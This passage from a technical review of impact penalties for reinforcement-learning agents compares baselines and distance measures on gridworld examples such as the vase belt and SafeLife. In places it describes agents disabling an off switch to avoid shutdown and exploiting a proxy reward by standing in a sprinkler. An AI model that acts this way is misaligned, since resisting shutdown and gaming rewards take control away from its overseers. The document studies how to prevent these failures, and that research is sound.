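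In its simplest form, though, the stepwise comparison misses delayed harm. In the table, an agent that puts the vase back on the belt scores 50, the same as one that leaves it safe. Putting the vase on the belt breaks nothing at that step. By the time the vase hits the floor, the agent has been idle for a while, and the vase breaks in the comparison world too. An agent could likewise drop a vase from a tall building without any penalty for breaking it.

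Inaction rollouts close most of this gap. After each action, the designer simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more. One future starts from the actual state and the other from the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped the action. In the version of Krakovna and colleagues, the distance between the two futures is, for the simplest deviation measure,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{j \ge 0} \gamma^j\, d\big(s_{t+j}^{(t)},\; s_{t+j}^{(t-1)}\big)$$

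The weights are the same as in the occupancy measure, so lasting damage counts more than brief damage. For measures based on the value of a state, they average the values along each future and then take the difference. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two futures at a single later step, which is easier to compute but leaves out anything that happens after that step.

A one-step comparison can miss a large part of an action's effect. Turner and colleagues work through a case in which the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch in one of the first two steps. Their penalty measures changes in how much reward the agent could still collect on other tasks, and here the only other task gives one point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, it can collect $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does nothing at step 1, it can still disable the switch at step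 2 and collect $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the one-step difference is only 1. If the baseline is instead a rollout in which the agent stays idle, it ends in shutdown and the difference is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of $\gamma = 0.996$.

### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures. The first, unreachability, is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach other states, and attainable utility is the average change in the reward it could earn on other tasks. The researchers also varied whether slow routes count for less than fast ones (discounting) and, for the last two measures, whether gains count as well as losses. They always used rollouts with the stepwise baseline.

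The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 random seeds. A perfect simulator provided the outcomes of doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. They scaled performance so that the desired behaviour scores 1 and interference or offsetting scores 0.

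| Baseline | Sushi belt (interference) | Vase belt (offsetting) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail; unreachability passes | Every measure passes |
| Inaction | Every measure passes | Most versions fail; undiscounted unreachability passes, as does undiscounted relative reachability if only losses count |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Every measure passes | Every measure passes |

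Unreachability passes on the sushi belt only because the belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and has no effect on behaviour. On the vase belt, the undiscounted versions that pass under inaction do so because they ignore any change that the agent could reverse. Taking a vase off the belt is such a change, so it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. Offsetting therefore depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. With discounted attainable utility that counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to incomplete convergence.

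The failures are more informative than the passes, because a failure means that none of the eight weights worked, even though the tuning used information that a real designer would not have. The gridworlds also make the faults easy to trigger. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps with or without the sushi, so even a tiny penalty determines which route it takes. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so these two tests measure whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour, not whether it prevents damage. A separate test, with a box that can get stuck in a corner, measured whether a penalty prevents damage, and there the deviation measure determined the result regardless of the baseline.

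Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five gridworlds, four of them from earlier work, using attainable utility with randomly generated tasks and a fixed penalty weight. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. With the inaction baseline, it rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. Their full method, which used a stepwise inaction baseline and nine-step rollouts, passed all five tests.

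The two studies had different results for the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues report that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, while the starting-state agent of Turner and colleagues disabled it. The penalty weight may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned theirs, whereas Turner and colleagues used 0.67 and say that their agent leaves the switch alone only at weights above 1.

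### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines work best for an agent that can safely stop. Krakovna and colleagues raise the case of a car on a winding road. If the agent lets go of the wheel at any moment, the car crashes, so every action is compared with a crash. The agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent is even penalised for staying on the road.

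Lindner and colleagues make the same objection using the example of a car on a motorway. They consider it especially serious for stepwise inaction, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. But starting the comparison earlier does not always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the first state, so inaction from that point also leads to a crash.

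In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline should represent what happens by default, and need not be safe or good at anything. Bad outcomes of the default are not side effects, because the agent did not cause them, and the baseline is meant to filter them out. This is a good answer for a cleaning robot in a room where someone else is about to break a vase. It is less convincing for the driver, because a driver who lets go of the wheel causes the crash that follows.

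A better default for the car would be to keep following the road, as the 2018 paper suggests, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues add that experts could write a safe policy by hand, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider finding safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used there.

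Rollouts have a related weakness. They simulate the agent doing nothing after its current action, so if a robot jumps, the simulation includes a fall that the real robot would avoid by planning its landing. Lindner and colleagues propose letting the simulated agent continue with its current policy instead.

Stepwise inaction is still used despite these objections. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it does not penalise the same action repeatedly and does not penalise doing nothing. The paper's gridworlds follow a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who fell in. The agent has to reach a goal, and smashing vats can shorten its route. In a world where nobody was trapped, the penalty raised the share of vats left unbroken from 4% to over 99%.

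With a person inside the vat, the same penalty cut the rescue rate from 99% to 0.3%. The agents without a penalty had rescued people only because the vat was on their shortest route. The person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalised for breaking the vat but not for leaving them there. Tong and colleagues kept the same baseline but added a separate reward for improving other people's situation, which raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

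The default does not have to be inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalises each action relative to a designated cautious action, such as deferring or doing nothing, in the same state.

### Harm that the agent ought to undo

Stepwise inaction removes all offsetting, including a kind that people want. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the example of an agent that leaves a house to go to a shop. It has to open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

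With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the simulated future includes the wind. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing it brings no reward, and if the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, closing it is penalised as much as opening it was. An inaction baseline that runs from the start handles this case correctly. In that baseline the agent never left, the door stayed shut and the vase is whole, so closing the door brings the agent back towards the baseline.

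Putting the saved vase back on the belt and closing the door both undo an earlier action, but saving the vase was the purpose of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means to it. Neither baseline contains this information. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) therefore presents the choice of baseline as a trade-off.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start and letting the task reward prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the vase example, the designer would reward the agent at every step while the vase is whole, rather than once for taking it off the belt. A reward above one point per step would make keeping the vase safe worthwhile for the agent. They argue that this is a fair demand on the designer, who cannot list every side effect but should be able to say what the task is meant to achieve.

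Lindner and colleagues have three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real side effects. In the vase example, a payment of more than one point per step could also cover one point of other damage at each of those steps.
- Many tasks have no final state to pay for, because the reward arrives bit by bit along the way.
- An agent that goes on earning after its task is finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

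They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and suggest looking at causes. If the designer has a causal graph of the environment, the consequences of the task are everything downstream of the goal state. The designer could then choose a baseline that forbids the agent from undoing those consequences but leaves it free to undo everything else. This would protect the saved vase and still allow the agent to close the door. The approach works only for tasks with a clear goal state, and drawing a causal graph of a real household would take considerable work.

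### Small actions with large effects

Any baseline that follows one simulated history can make a trivial act look high-impact when small causes have large effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of this, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The two histories now differ enormously, but nobody would call making breakfast a high-impact act, and many other small events could have swung the same election.

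Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem affects both the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement leads to a future unlike the one that follows from standing still, so almost any movement incurs a high penalty. A large penalty weight therefore makes the agent do nothing, while a weight small enough to let it move may not prevent it from causing real damage.

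It matters less if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects, because the agent can do its normal work without them. The problem gets worse as agents improve, since an agent with a better model of the world can predict more of the differences its actions will make. Giving the agent a coarser description of the world helps somewhat, but a changed weather pattern can still be visible. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories. The AI could not have predicted which breakfast would lead to Alice's election, so her chance of winning is about the same either way.

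### A policy that already does the task

The fourth option is to compare the agent with a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The designer runs this policy, or uses existing data from it, and records which states it visits. In the example of the car on the winding road, the reference policy keeps the car on the road and the coffee in its cup, so spilling the coffee counts as a difference.

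A reference policy can also remove the incentive for offsetting. If the reference policy takes the vase off the belt and leaves it off, then under the earlier scoring an agent that does the same gets the full 50 points, and one that puts the vase back gets 35. Using the starting state as the baseline gives the same scores here. But the two baselines differ on the sushi belt, because a reference policy that walks straight to the goal lets the customer eat the sushi.

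To use a reference policy as the baseline, the designer needs a policy that already does the task tolerably, and needs a new one for each task. Doing nothing is the same policy for every task, which is part of its appeal to Krakovna and colleagues, who want a task-independent baseline. If nobody has performed the task yet, there may be no one to imitate. Habits in the reference policy also become part of the baseline. If human drivers routinely exceed the speed limit, speeding is not a deviation, and if the people a robot imitates often knock over vases, the robot may do so too.

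The vase belt example gives some idea of how well the reference policy has to perform to be "tolerably" good. If it saved the vase in only one run out of ten, an agent that saved the vase every time would be far from the baseline. The agent could get closer by putting the vase back on the belt in most runs, so the incentive to offset would return.

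## Does comparing whole distributions remove interference and offsetting?

An occupancy penalty compares how the agent and its baseline spend a whole run, or many runs. With inaction as the baseline, it still strongly favours offsetting on the vase belt, even though it may seem hard for the agent to lower such a penalty by undoing its work at the end. The calculation that shows this is new to both literatures and uses only the definitions of occupancy and distance.

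### The vase belt in shares of time

In the same 20-step episode as before, taking the vase off the belt earns 50 points. An untouched vase breaks at step 4, but if the agent takes it off at step 2 and puts it back at step 3, it breaks at step 6. In this example, the penalty distinguishes only three conditions of the vase, and every step counts equally.

| Behaviour | On the belt | Off the belt | Broken |
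|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Rescue the vase and stop | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The simplest distance between two such rows is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu, \nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |\mu(s) - \nu(s)|$$

This distance is the share of time that would have to move between states to turn one distribution into the other. Measured from doing nothing, it is 0.95 for the agent that rescues the vase and stops, but only 0.10 for the agent that puts the vase back. Both earn 50 points, so they differ only in their penalty. Of the three behaviours, putting the vase back scores best at any positive penalty weight up to 500, and leaving the vase alone scores best above that. Rescuing the vase and leaving it safe is not best at any positive weight.

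With KL or χ² divergence, the task itself becomes impossible. The vase is never off the belt under inaction, so both rescues have an infinite penalty, however small the weight. (The guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues assumes that the agent stays within states the reference policy visits, which excludes this case.)

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for every step on which the task's result still holds. This also works with total variation. Suppose the agent earns $r$ times the share of time the vase spends off the belt. Rescuing the vase and stopping then scores $0.95(r - \lambda)$, while rescuing it and putting it back scores $0.05r - 0.10\lambda$. If $r$ is greater than $\lambda$, the agent does best to rescue the vase and stop. Otherwise it does best to do nothing, so offsetting is never the best choice. But no finite reward can outweigh an infinite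 KL or χ² penalty.

### How well must the reference policy do the task?

Now replace inaction with a reference policy that rescues the vase and leaves it safe in a fraction $q$ of episodes, and does nothing in the others. Its shares of time are $0.15 - 0.10q$ on the belt, $0.95q$ off the belt and $0.85(1-q)$ broken. For $q = 0.5$ these are 0.10, 0.475 and 0.425, and the two χ² divergences are

$$\text{stop:}\quad \frac{0.05^2}{0.10} + \frac{0.95^2}{0.475} - 1 \approx 0.93$$

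$$\text{put back:}\quad \frac{0.20^2}{0.10} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.475} + \frac{0.75^2}{0.425} - 1 \approx 0.73$$

A reference policy that succeeds half the time therefore still favours offsetting. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. Its last column gives the put-back rate with the lowest χ² penalty for an agent that always rescues the vase but puts it back in some episodes.

| Reference policy rescues the vase in | TV, stop | TV, put back | χ², stop | χ², put back | Put-back rate with lowest χ² |
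|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of episodes | 0.95 | 0.10 | infinite | infinite | none is finite |
| 10% | 0.855 | 0.06 | 8.5 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 53% |
| 90% | 0.095 | 0.805 | 0.10 | 6.3 | 11% |
| 100% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | infinite | 0% |

If the agent has to do the same thing in every episode, stopping becomes the better choice once the reference policy succeeds in about 53% of episodes. This threshold is almost the same for both distances.

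An agent that can vary its behaviour between episodes still has a reason to offset when the reference policy usually succeeds. If the reference policy succeeds 90% of the time, the agent can cut its χ² penalty from 0.10 to less than 0.001 by putting the vase back in about one episode in nine. It does this after collecting the reward, so it loses none. Putting the vase back reproduces the reference policy's failures at roughly the rate they occur. The incentive to offset therefore weakens as the reference policy gets better at the task, and disappears only when the reference policy never fails. Taking the square root of χ², as Laidlaw and colleagues do, changes none of these comparisons, because a smaller divergence also has a smaller root.

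The reference policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, such as a model of human driving, already do their tasks reasonably well, so those experiments were unlikely to reveal offsetting even if the penalty can cause it. Offsetting is a greater risk for a new task that nobody has done, where designers are also most likely to use inaction as the baseline.

### Comparing distributions step by step

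Pooling all the steps of an episode discards their order. We can instead compare the agent's distribution over states at each step with the baseline's distribution at the same step, then average the distances. For total variation, KL and χ², this average is never smaller than the pooled distance, because differences at separate steps cannot cancel.

The finer comparison does little to discourage offsetting when the baseline is inaction. The agent that rescues the vase and stops differs from the baseline at 19 of the 20 steps, so its average total variation distance is still 0.95. The agent that puts the vase back differs at only three steps, one while the vase is off the belt and two while it is still whole after the baseline vase has broken. Its distance rises only from 0.10 to 0.15.

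Timing matters much more with χ² and an imperfect reference policy. From step 4 onwards, the vase in a reference run is either off the belt or broken. An agent that puts the vase back leaves it on the belt at steps 4 and 5, which never happens in a reference run, so its step-by-step penalty is infinite. The penalty is infinite even if the reference policy rescues the vase in only one episode out of ten.

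But comparing step by step also penalises harmless delays. If the reference policy always takes the vase off at step 2 and the agent does so at step 3, the step-by-step χ² penalty is infinite, while the pooled penalty is about 0.05.

Research on imitation has the same problem. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn a task from one video. A common method, optimal transport, pairs the agent's frames with similar frames in the video and rewards the agent for close matches. It ignores order, and the paper gives an example in which an agent that visits the subgoals backwards receives as much reward as one that visits them in the correct order. Another method pairs only frames from similar times, but it fails when the agent and the demonstrator move at different speeds. A slow agent that never reaches the later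 subgoals can then receive more reward than one that finishes the task.

Huey and colleagues instead reward the agent for covering the frames in the right order at any speed. On simulated robot-arm tasks with mistimed videos, this achieved an average return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method, on a scale where the expert scores 1. An impact penalty might use order in a similar way, since the sequence "off the belt, on the belt, broken" never occurs in a reference run. Huey and colleagues measured only task success, so it is still unknown whether using order would reduce side effects.

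Naiff and Goel discuss a different compromise: the agent plans several steps at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing over the same steps. Each new comparison starts from the current state, so a vase already off the belt becomes part of the baseline. With five-step windows on the vase belt, the average total variation distance is 0.20 for stopping and 0.10 for putting the vase back. Offsetting still has the smaller distance, but the gap is 0.10 instead of 0.85.

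The windows also miss delayed harm. The vase that the agent put back breaks at step 6, just after the first window closes. Naiff and Goel accept some short-term offsetting but worry more about reversing old changes, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

### Chance events and averages over episodes

Interference looks easier to prevent. If the reference policy runs in the same changing world as the agent, its occupancy also reflects natural changes. An occupancy penalty therefore passes the formal test for interference, as the inaction baseline does, and it passes even when events are partly random.

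However, in that test the agent has no task, and some interference benefits the agent only when it has one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room where a human walks in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the human alone in those cases and to avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%.

Suppose the robot's fastest route breaks the vase in 10% of runs, whether or not the human comes in. The vase is then broken in 19% of runs. If the robot also keeps the human out of the room, the figure returns to the baseline of 10%. This reduces a χ² penalty on how often the vase ends up broken from 0.09 to zero, so the robot can lower its penalty by interfering with the human to offset its own damage.

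A run-by-run comparison gives the opposite result. It compares what happened to the vase in each run with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing and the human had behaved the same way. The robot that leaves the human alone changes the outcome in 9% of runs, always by breaking a vase that would have survived. The robot that blocks the human changes the outcome in 18% of runs, because it also saves vases that the human would have broken. Krakovna and colleagues favour this kind of comparison but say it is unclear how to do it in the real world, where, unlike in a simulator, nobody can replay the same chance events.

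A simpler idea is to calculate a penalty for each episode separately and then average the penalties. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this differs from a penalty on the average distribution. For any convex distance $D$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$D\big(\mathbb{E}[d] \,\|\, \nu\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D(d \,\|\, \nu)\big]$$

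where $d$ is the share of time spent in each state during one episode. An agent can match the reference policy on average without resembling that average in any single episode. Mutti and colleagues argue that this matters most when a policy will run only once or a few times, as when a robot trained in simulation starts work in the real world.

For example, suppose an expert spends a third of the time in one state and two thirds in another. In 12-step episodes, a policy optimised for the average distribution matches these proportions on average but misses them in some episodes. A policy that remembers what it has already done in the episode can match them every time. But finding such a policy can be much harder, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length.

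Per-episode penalties work well for an expert whose episodes all look alike, but badly for the reference policy that rescues the vase half the time. Each of that policy's episodes ends with the vase either safe or broken, and in both cases the episode has a χ² divergence of 0.93 from the policy's own average. An agent that puts the vase back in every episode has a divergence of only 0.73. The reference policy therefore no longer has the lowest penalty, and the per-episode version fails the interference test that the pooled version passes.

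### Reference data from an earlier world

The argument that comparing whole distributions removes interference also depends on running the reference policy under present conditions. This is straightforward with a simulator. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, for instance, samples trajectories from the reference policy, and where states and actions are discrete it can estimate occupancy by counting them. Without a simulator, the reference data may record how people behaved months or years ago, and the world may have changed since.

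In the earlier house example, a cat gave the vase a 1% chance of breaking at each step. Suppose the family gets a second cat after making the recording, and the chance rises to 5%. Even if the robot never goes near the vase, its χ² penalty is now 0.68, the same as the hurried robot's penalty for causing that much breakage itself. The penalty falls to zero if the robot shuts out the new cat, and to 0.09 if it shuts out both cats so that the vase never breaks. If the recording had contained no broken vase, the penalty would be infinite unless the robot prevented every breakage.

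*Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem that arises when agents learn from data recorded under several sets of conditions. In one of its examples, a self-driving car can cross junctions safely at high speed in light traffic but not in dense traffic, so imitating the states in the light-traffic data would mislead it in dense traffic. The method therefore keeps the agent's distribution close to the expert's only over globally accessible states, which are states that some policy can reach under every set of conditions.

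This helps when a state in the old data has become impossible. It would not help with the cats, because the vase can be whole or broken whether there is one cat or two. Both states pass the filter, since only their frequencies have changed. Xue and colleagues designed the method to transfer skills between environments, so this limits its use for impact penalties but isn't a fault in their work.

The designer could instead predict what the baseline would look like now. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try this for systems that choose what people see online and can change their tastes by doing so. Penalising any departure from a user's initial tastes would encourage the system to keep those tastes fixed, interfering with changes that might have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second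 baseline, which is how the user's tastes would have developed if they had seen a random selection of items. They train a model on past interactions to predict this, then compare at each step how well the recommended items suit the user's actual tastes and the predicted ones.

In tests with simulated users, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −1.09 when the same items were judged by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. The penalty gave equal weight to users' initial tastes and to the moving baseline set by random recommendations, so the improvement cannot be credited to the moving baseline alone. The predictions also depend on past data and would become outdated if people began to respond differently to what they see.

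## What counts as a state, and how far apart are two distributions?

The vase belt calculations defined the state by the condition of the vase and ignored the agent's position, which strongly affected the results. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with a vase in it during a 20-step run, and the baseline is a robot that stays on its dock. The working robot leaves the dock after the first step. A careful robot goes round the vase, while a careless one breaks it at step 4.

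| What the state records | Total variation, careful robot | Total variation, careless robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's position and vase | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Vase only | 0 | 0.85 |
| Robot's position only | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With the fuller description, both robots spend 95% of the run in states that the idle robot never enters. The distance is already at its maximum for a robot that leaves at once, so breaking the vase does not increase it. KL and χ² are infinite for both robots. Recording only the vase ranks the two robots correctly, but scratching the floor then incurs no penalty, because the floor is not in the description.

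A reference policy that crosses the room removes part of the problem. If it takes the careful robot's route, the distances on the fuller description are 0 and 0.85. But a harmless detour through squares that the reference policy never enters still has an infinite χ² penalty.

### The spinning fan

Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an impact penalty may be very sensitive to how the state is represented. They wrote that a spinning fan could count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation and how the distance between states is measured.

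If the fan has twelve blade positions and advances by one each step, it differs from its starting state in eleven of every twelve steps. Over each full turn, it spends one twelfth of its steps in each position, so its occupancy stays the same from turn to turn. If the state records only whether the fan is on, the state doesn't change while the fan runs.

The description also determines what an agent can do to the fan without a penalty. If the agent brushes against the fan and sets it back by one position, a step-by-step comparison with an undisturbed fan will show a different position at every later step, but the occupancy of each position will stay the same. Stopping the fan does incur an occupancy penalty, because it moves 92% of the fan's time to a single position. Making the fan spin backwards leaves occupancy unchanged, so the penalty is zero unless the state also records the direction.

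Naiff and Goel point out that any action changes the world in an enormous number of ways at the level of atoms. Hardly any of these changes matter, so a useful measure has to depend on which ones people care about.

Armstrong and Levinstein try to rely less on knowing what people care about. They suggest listing billions of variables that describe the world and treating two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because they only define which worlds count as the same. The list has to be long enough that the AI could not have a large effect without changing most of the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI might take control and then set all the variables to any values, so the penalty has to stop it before it can do so.

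A list of variables can also be too coarse to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison. The AI picks the reaction that yields the most product for the least waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant and a lower one leaves the risk of poison. They also point out that a capable AI may do better by changing its own description of the world, in which case the designer would no longer control how detailed that description is.

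### States alone, or states and actions?

An occupancy penalty can compare how much time the agent and the baseline spend in each state, or in each state-action pair. With KL divergence, the penalty on pairs equals the penalty on states plus the action penalty. A penalty on states alone therefore leaves the agent free to act differently from the baseline, as long as this doesn't change how much time it spends in each state.

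Laidlaw and colleagues show that the smaller penalty is enough if both the true reward and the proxy reward depend only on the state. Their lower bound on the true reward then holds with state occupancy in place of state-action occupancy, by the same proof. If either reward depends on the action, that proof no longer applies. Suppose a robot can call a lift by pressing the button or by shouting, and the lift comes either way. If the people nearby mind the shouting but the state does not record noise, no penalty on states will discourage it.

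The distinction between the two penalties depends partly on how the designer defines a state, since the state can include the last action, as Lindner and colleagues note. The proof also applies more broadly than Laidlaw and colleagues take it. It assumes only that both rewards are functions of the state, so it works for any description that contains everything the two rewards depend on. Grouping states never raises a χ² divergence, so the best description for this purpose is the coarsest one that still contains all of that information. Choosing it requires knowing exactly what the true reward depends on, and a designer who knew that would have much less need of a penalty.

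Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents with both kinds of penalty in four environments. Two were the traffic and insulin simulators. In the third, a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy reward omits the political cost. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a gridworld, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, using the best penalty weight tried for each method.

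| Environment | Reference policy | χ², states | χ², pairs | KL, states | KL, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −2.18 | −1.15 | −1.34 | −1.25 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −10.68 | −11.17 | −10.24 | −11.73 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −54.7 | −47.6 | −58.4 | −48.9 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 9.07 | 9.17 | 7.07 | 6.86 |

State-action pairs did better than states alone for insulin and traffic. The insulin result fits the theory, because the proxy reward there includes the cost of the dose, and the dose is the action. The traffic result is harder to explain, since the average speed of the cars is a property of the state. States alone did better in the pandemic task, and the differences in the tomato task were small.

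The traffic median for KL on states also doesn't show that one run probably failed. The standard deviation across the five runs is 22.6 thousand, about what we would expect if four runs went well and one ended near −57 thousand, the result without any penalty.

### Charging for distance moved

KL, χ² and total variation compare two distributions one state at a time, so they don't account for how similar different states are. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language models asked what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference model mostly answers "cat", one trained model mostly answers "kitten", and another mostly answers "table". KL is infinite for both trained models, and Jensen–Shannon, another common divergence, is the same for both, even though "kitten" is nearly right.

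The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, does take similarity into account. Picture one distribution as piles of earth and the other as the piles we want. The distance is the least total work needed to turn the first into the second, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels:

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\, d(i,j)$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the share of time moved from state $i$ to state $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the ground distance between them. The shares leaving each state $i$ must add up to $\mu(i)$, and the shares arriving at each state $j$ must add up to $\nu(j)$.

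For example, suppose a corridor of five squares has a chair in it. Under the baseline, the chair spends half its time on square 1 and half on square 2. One robot nudges the chair along a little, and another sometimes pushes it to the far end.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Total variation | KL and χ² | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | | |
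| Nudged | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | infinite | 1 |
| Pushed to the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | infinite | 2 |

Only the earth mover's distance distinguishes the two robots. Half of the first robot's time has to move two squares, and half of the second's has to move four. When the states lie along a line, the distance can be calculated as the area between the two cumulative distributions, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) explains. Over the first four squares, the running totals are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 for the baseline and 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the second robot. The four gaps add up to a distance of 2.

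The price of this is that somebody has to choose the ground distance. If every pair of different states is one unit apart, the earth mover's distance is just total variation. Any other choice amounts to an assumption about the true reward, because of the following bound:

$$|J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_b, R)| \le L\, W(\mu_\pi, \mu_b)$$

Here $L$ is the most that the reward can change per unit of ground distance. If the total variation distance is small, the expected value of any reward of bounded size changes little. A small earth mover's distance guarantees this only for rewards that change gradually as things move. For example, sliding a heater half a metre towards a curtain is a small change in distance but may be disastrous.

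The distance between two states can also be measured in steps. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) argues that straight-line distance may not reflect the structure of a decision problem, and instead uses the number of steps the agent would take to get from one state to the other. *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this as the expected number of steps before an agent following its current policy first reaches the second state. This distance is not symmetric. An agent can break a vase in one step but cannot mend it in any number of steps, so a penalty based on step counts would need to specify the direction. Both papers use the distance to get agents to reach new places or goals, and neither applies it to side effects.

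*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that comparing state-action pairs requires a single distance that covers both states and actions. For a car, the designer must also decide how many metres of difference in position count as much as one degree of difference in steering.

Na and colleagues trained language models with an approximation to the earth mover's distance, since the exact version is too slow to compute for a large vocabulary. Their models outperformed those trained with KL and related penalties. But the distance compares choices of the next token, so it still penalises changes in actions, and we can learn little from it about distances between states.

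### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is the fullest attempt to measure side effects by comparing distributions of states. It is a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. These rules produce patterns that stay still, repeat or spread chaotically.

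The agent walks around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. It earns three points for each cell it creates in a marked area, or one point for each unwanted red cell it removes. It also earns one point for reaching the exit. Green patterns earn no points, and many are fragile, so a careless agent destroys them on its way. Some levels also contain spawners, which create new yellow cells at random. If an agent walks through a yellow pattern, the pattern soon grows back.

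The baseline is the board as it would have developed without the agent. Chance and chaos make any single board a poor comparison, so Wainwright and Eckersley compare distributions. If an episode ends at step $t$, they run a copy of the starting board for $t$ steps with no agent, then record the next 1,000 boards. They also record 1,000 boards that follow the agent's last step. For each type of cell $\alpha$ and each square $x$, they calculate a density, which is the share of the recorded boards where that square holds that type:

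$$\rho_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\big[s(x) = \alpha\big]$$

The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of densities. The ground distance between two squares $k$ moves apart is $\tanh(k/5)$, which is 0.20 for one move, 0.76 for five and close to 1 beyond ten. If one set contains more cells than the other, each extra cell adds one unit to the score.

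A two-by-two block of green cells stays unchanged if nothing disturbs it. Under this formula, destroying the block scores 4. Replacing it with an identical block scores 0.76 if the new block is one square to the side, and about 3.8, nearly as much as destruction, if it is ten squares away. Wainwright and Eckersley call the measure somewhat ad hoc but list this behaviour among its advantages, along with the small distances it gives between random patterns of similar density.

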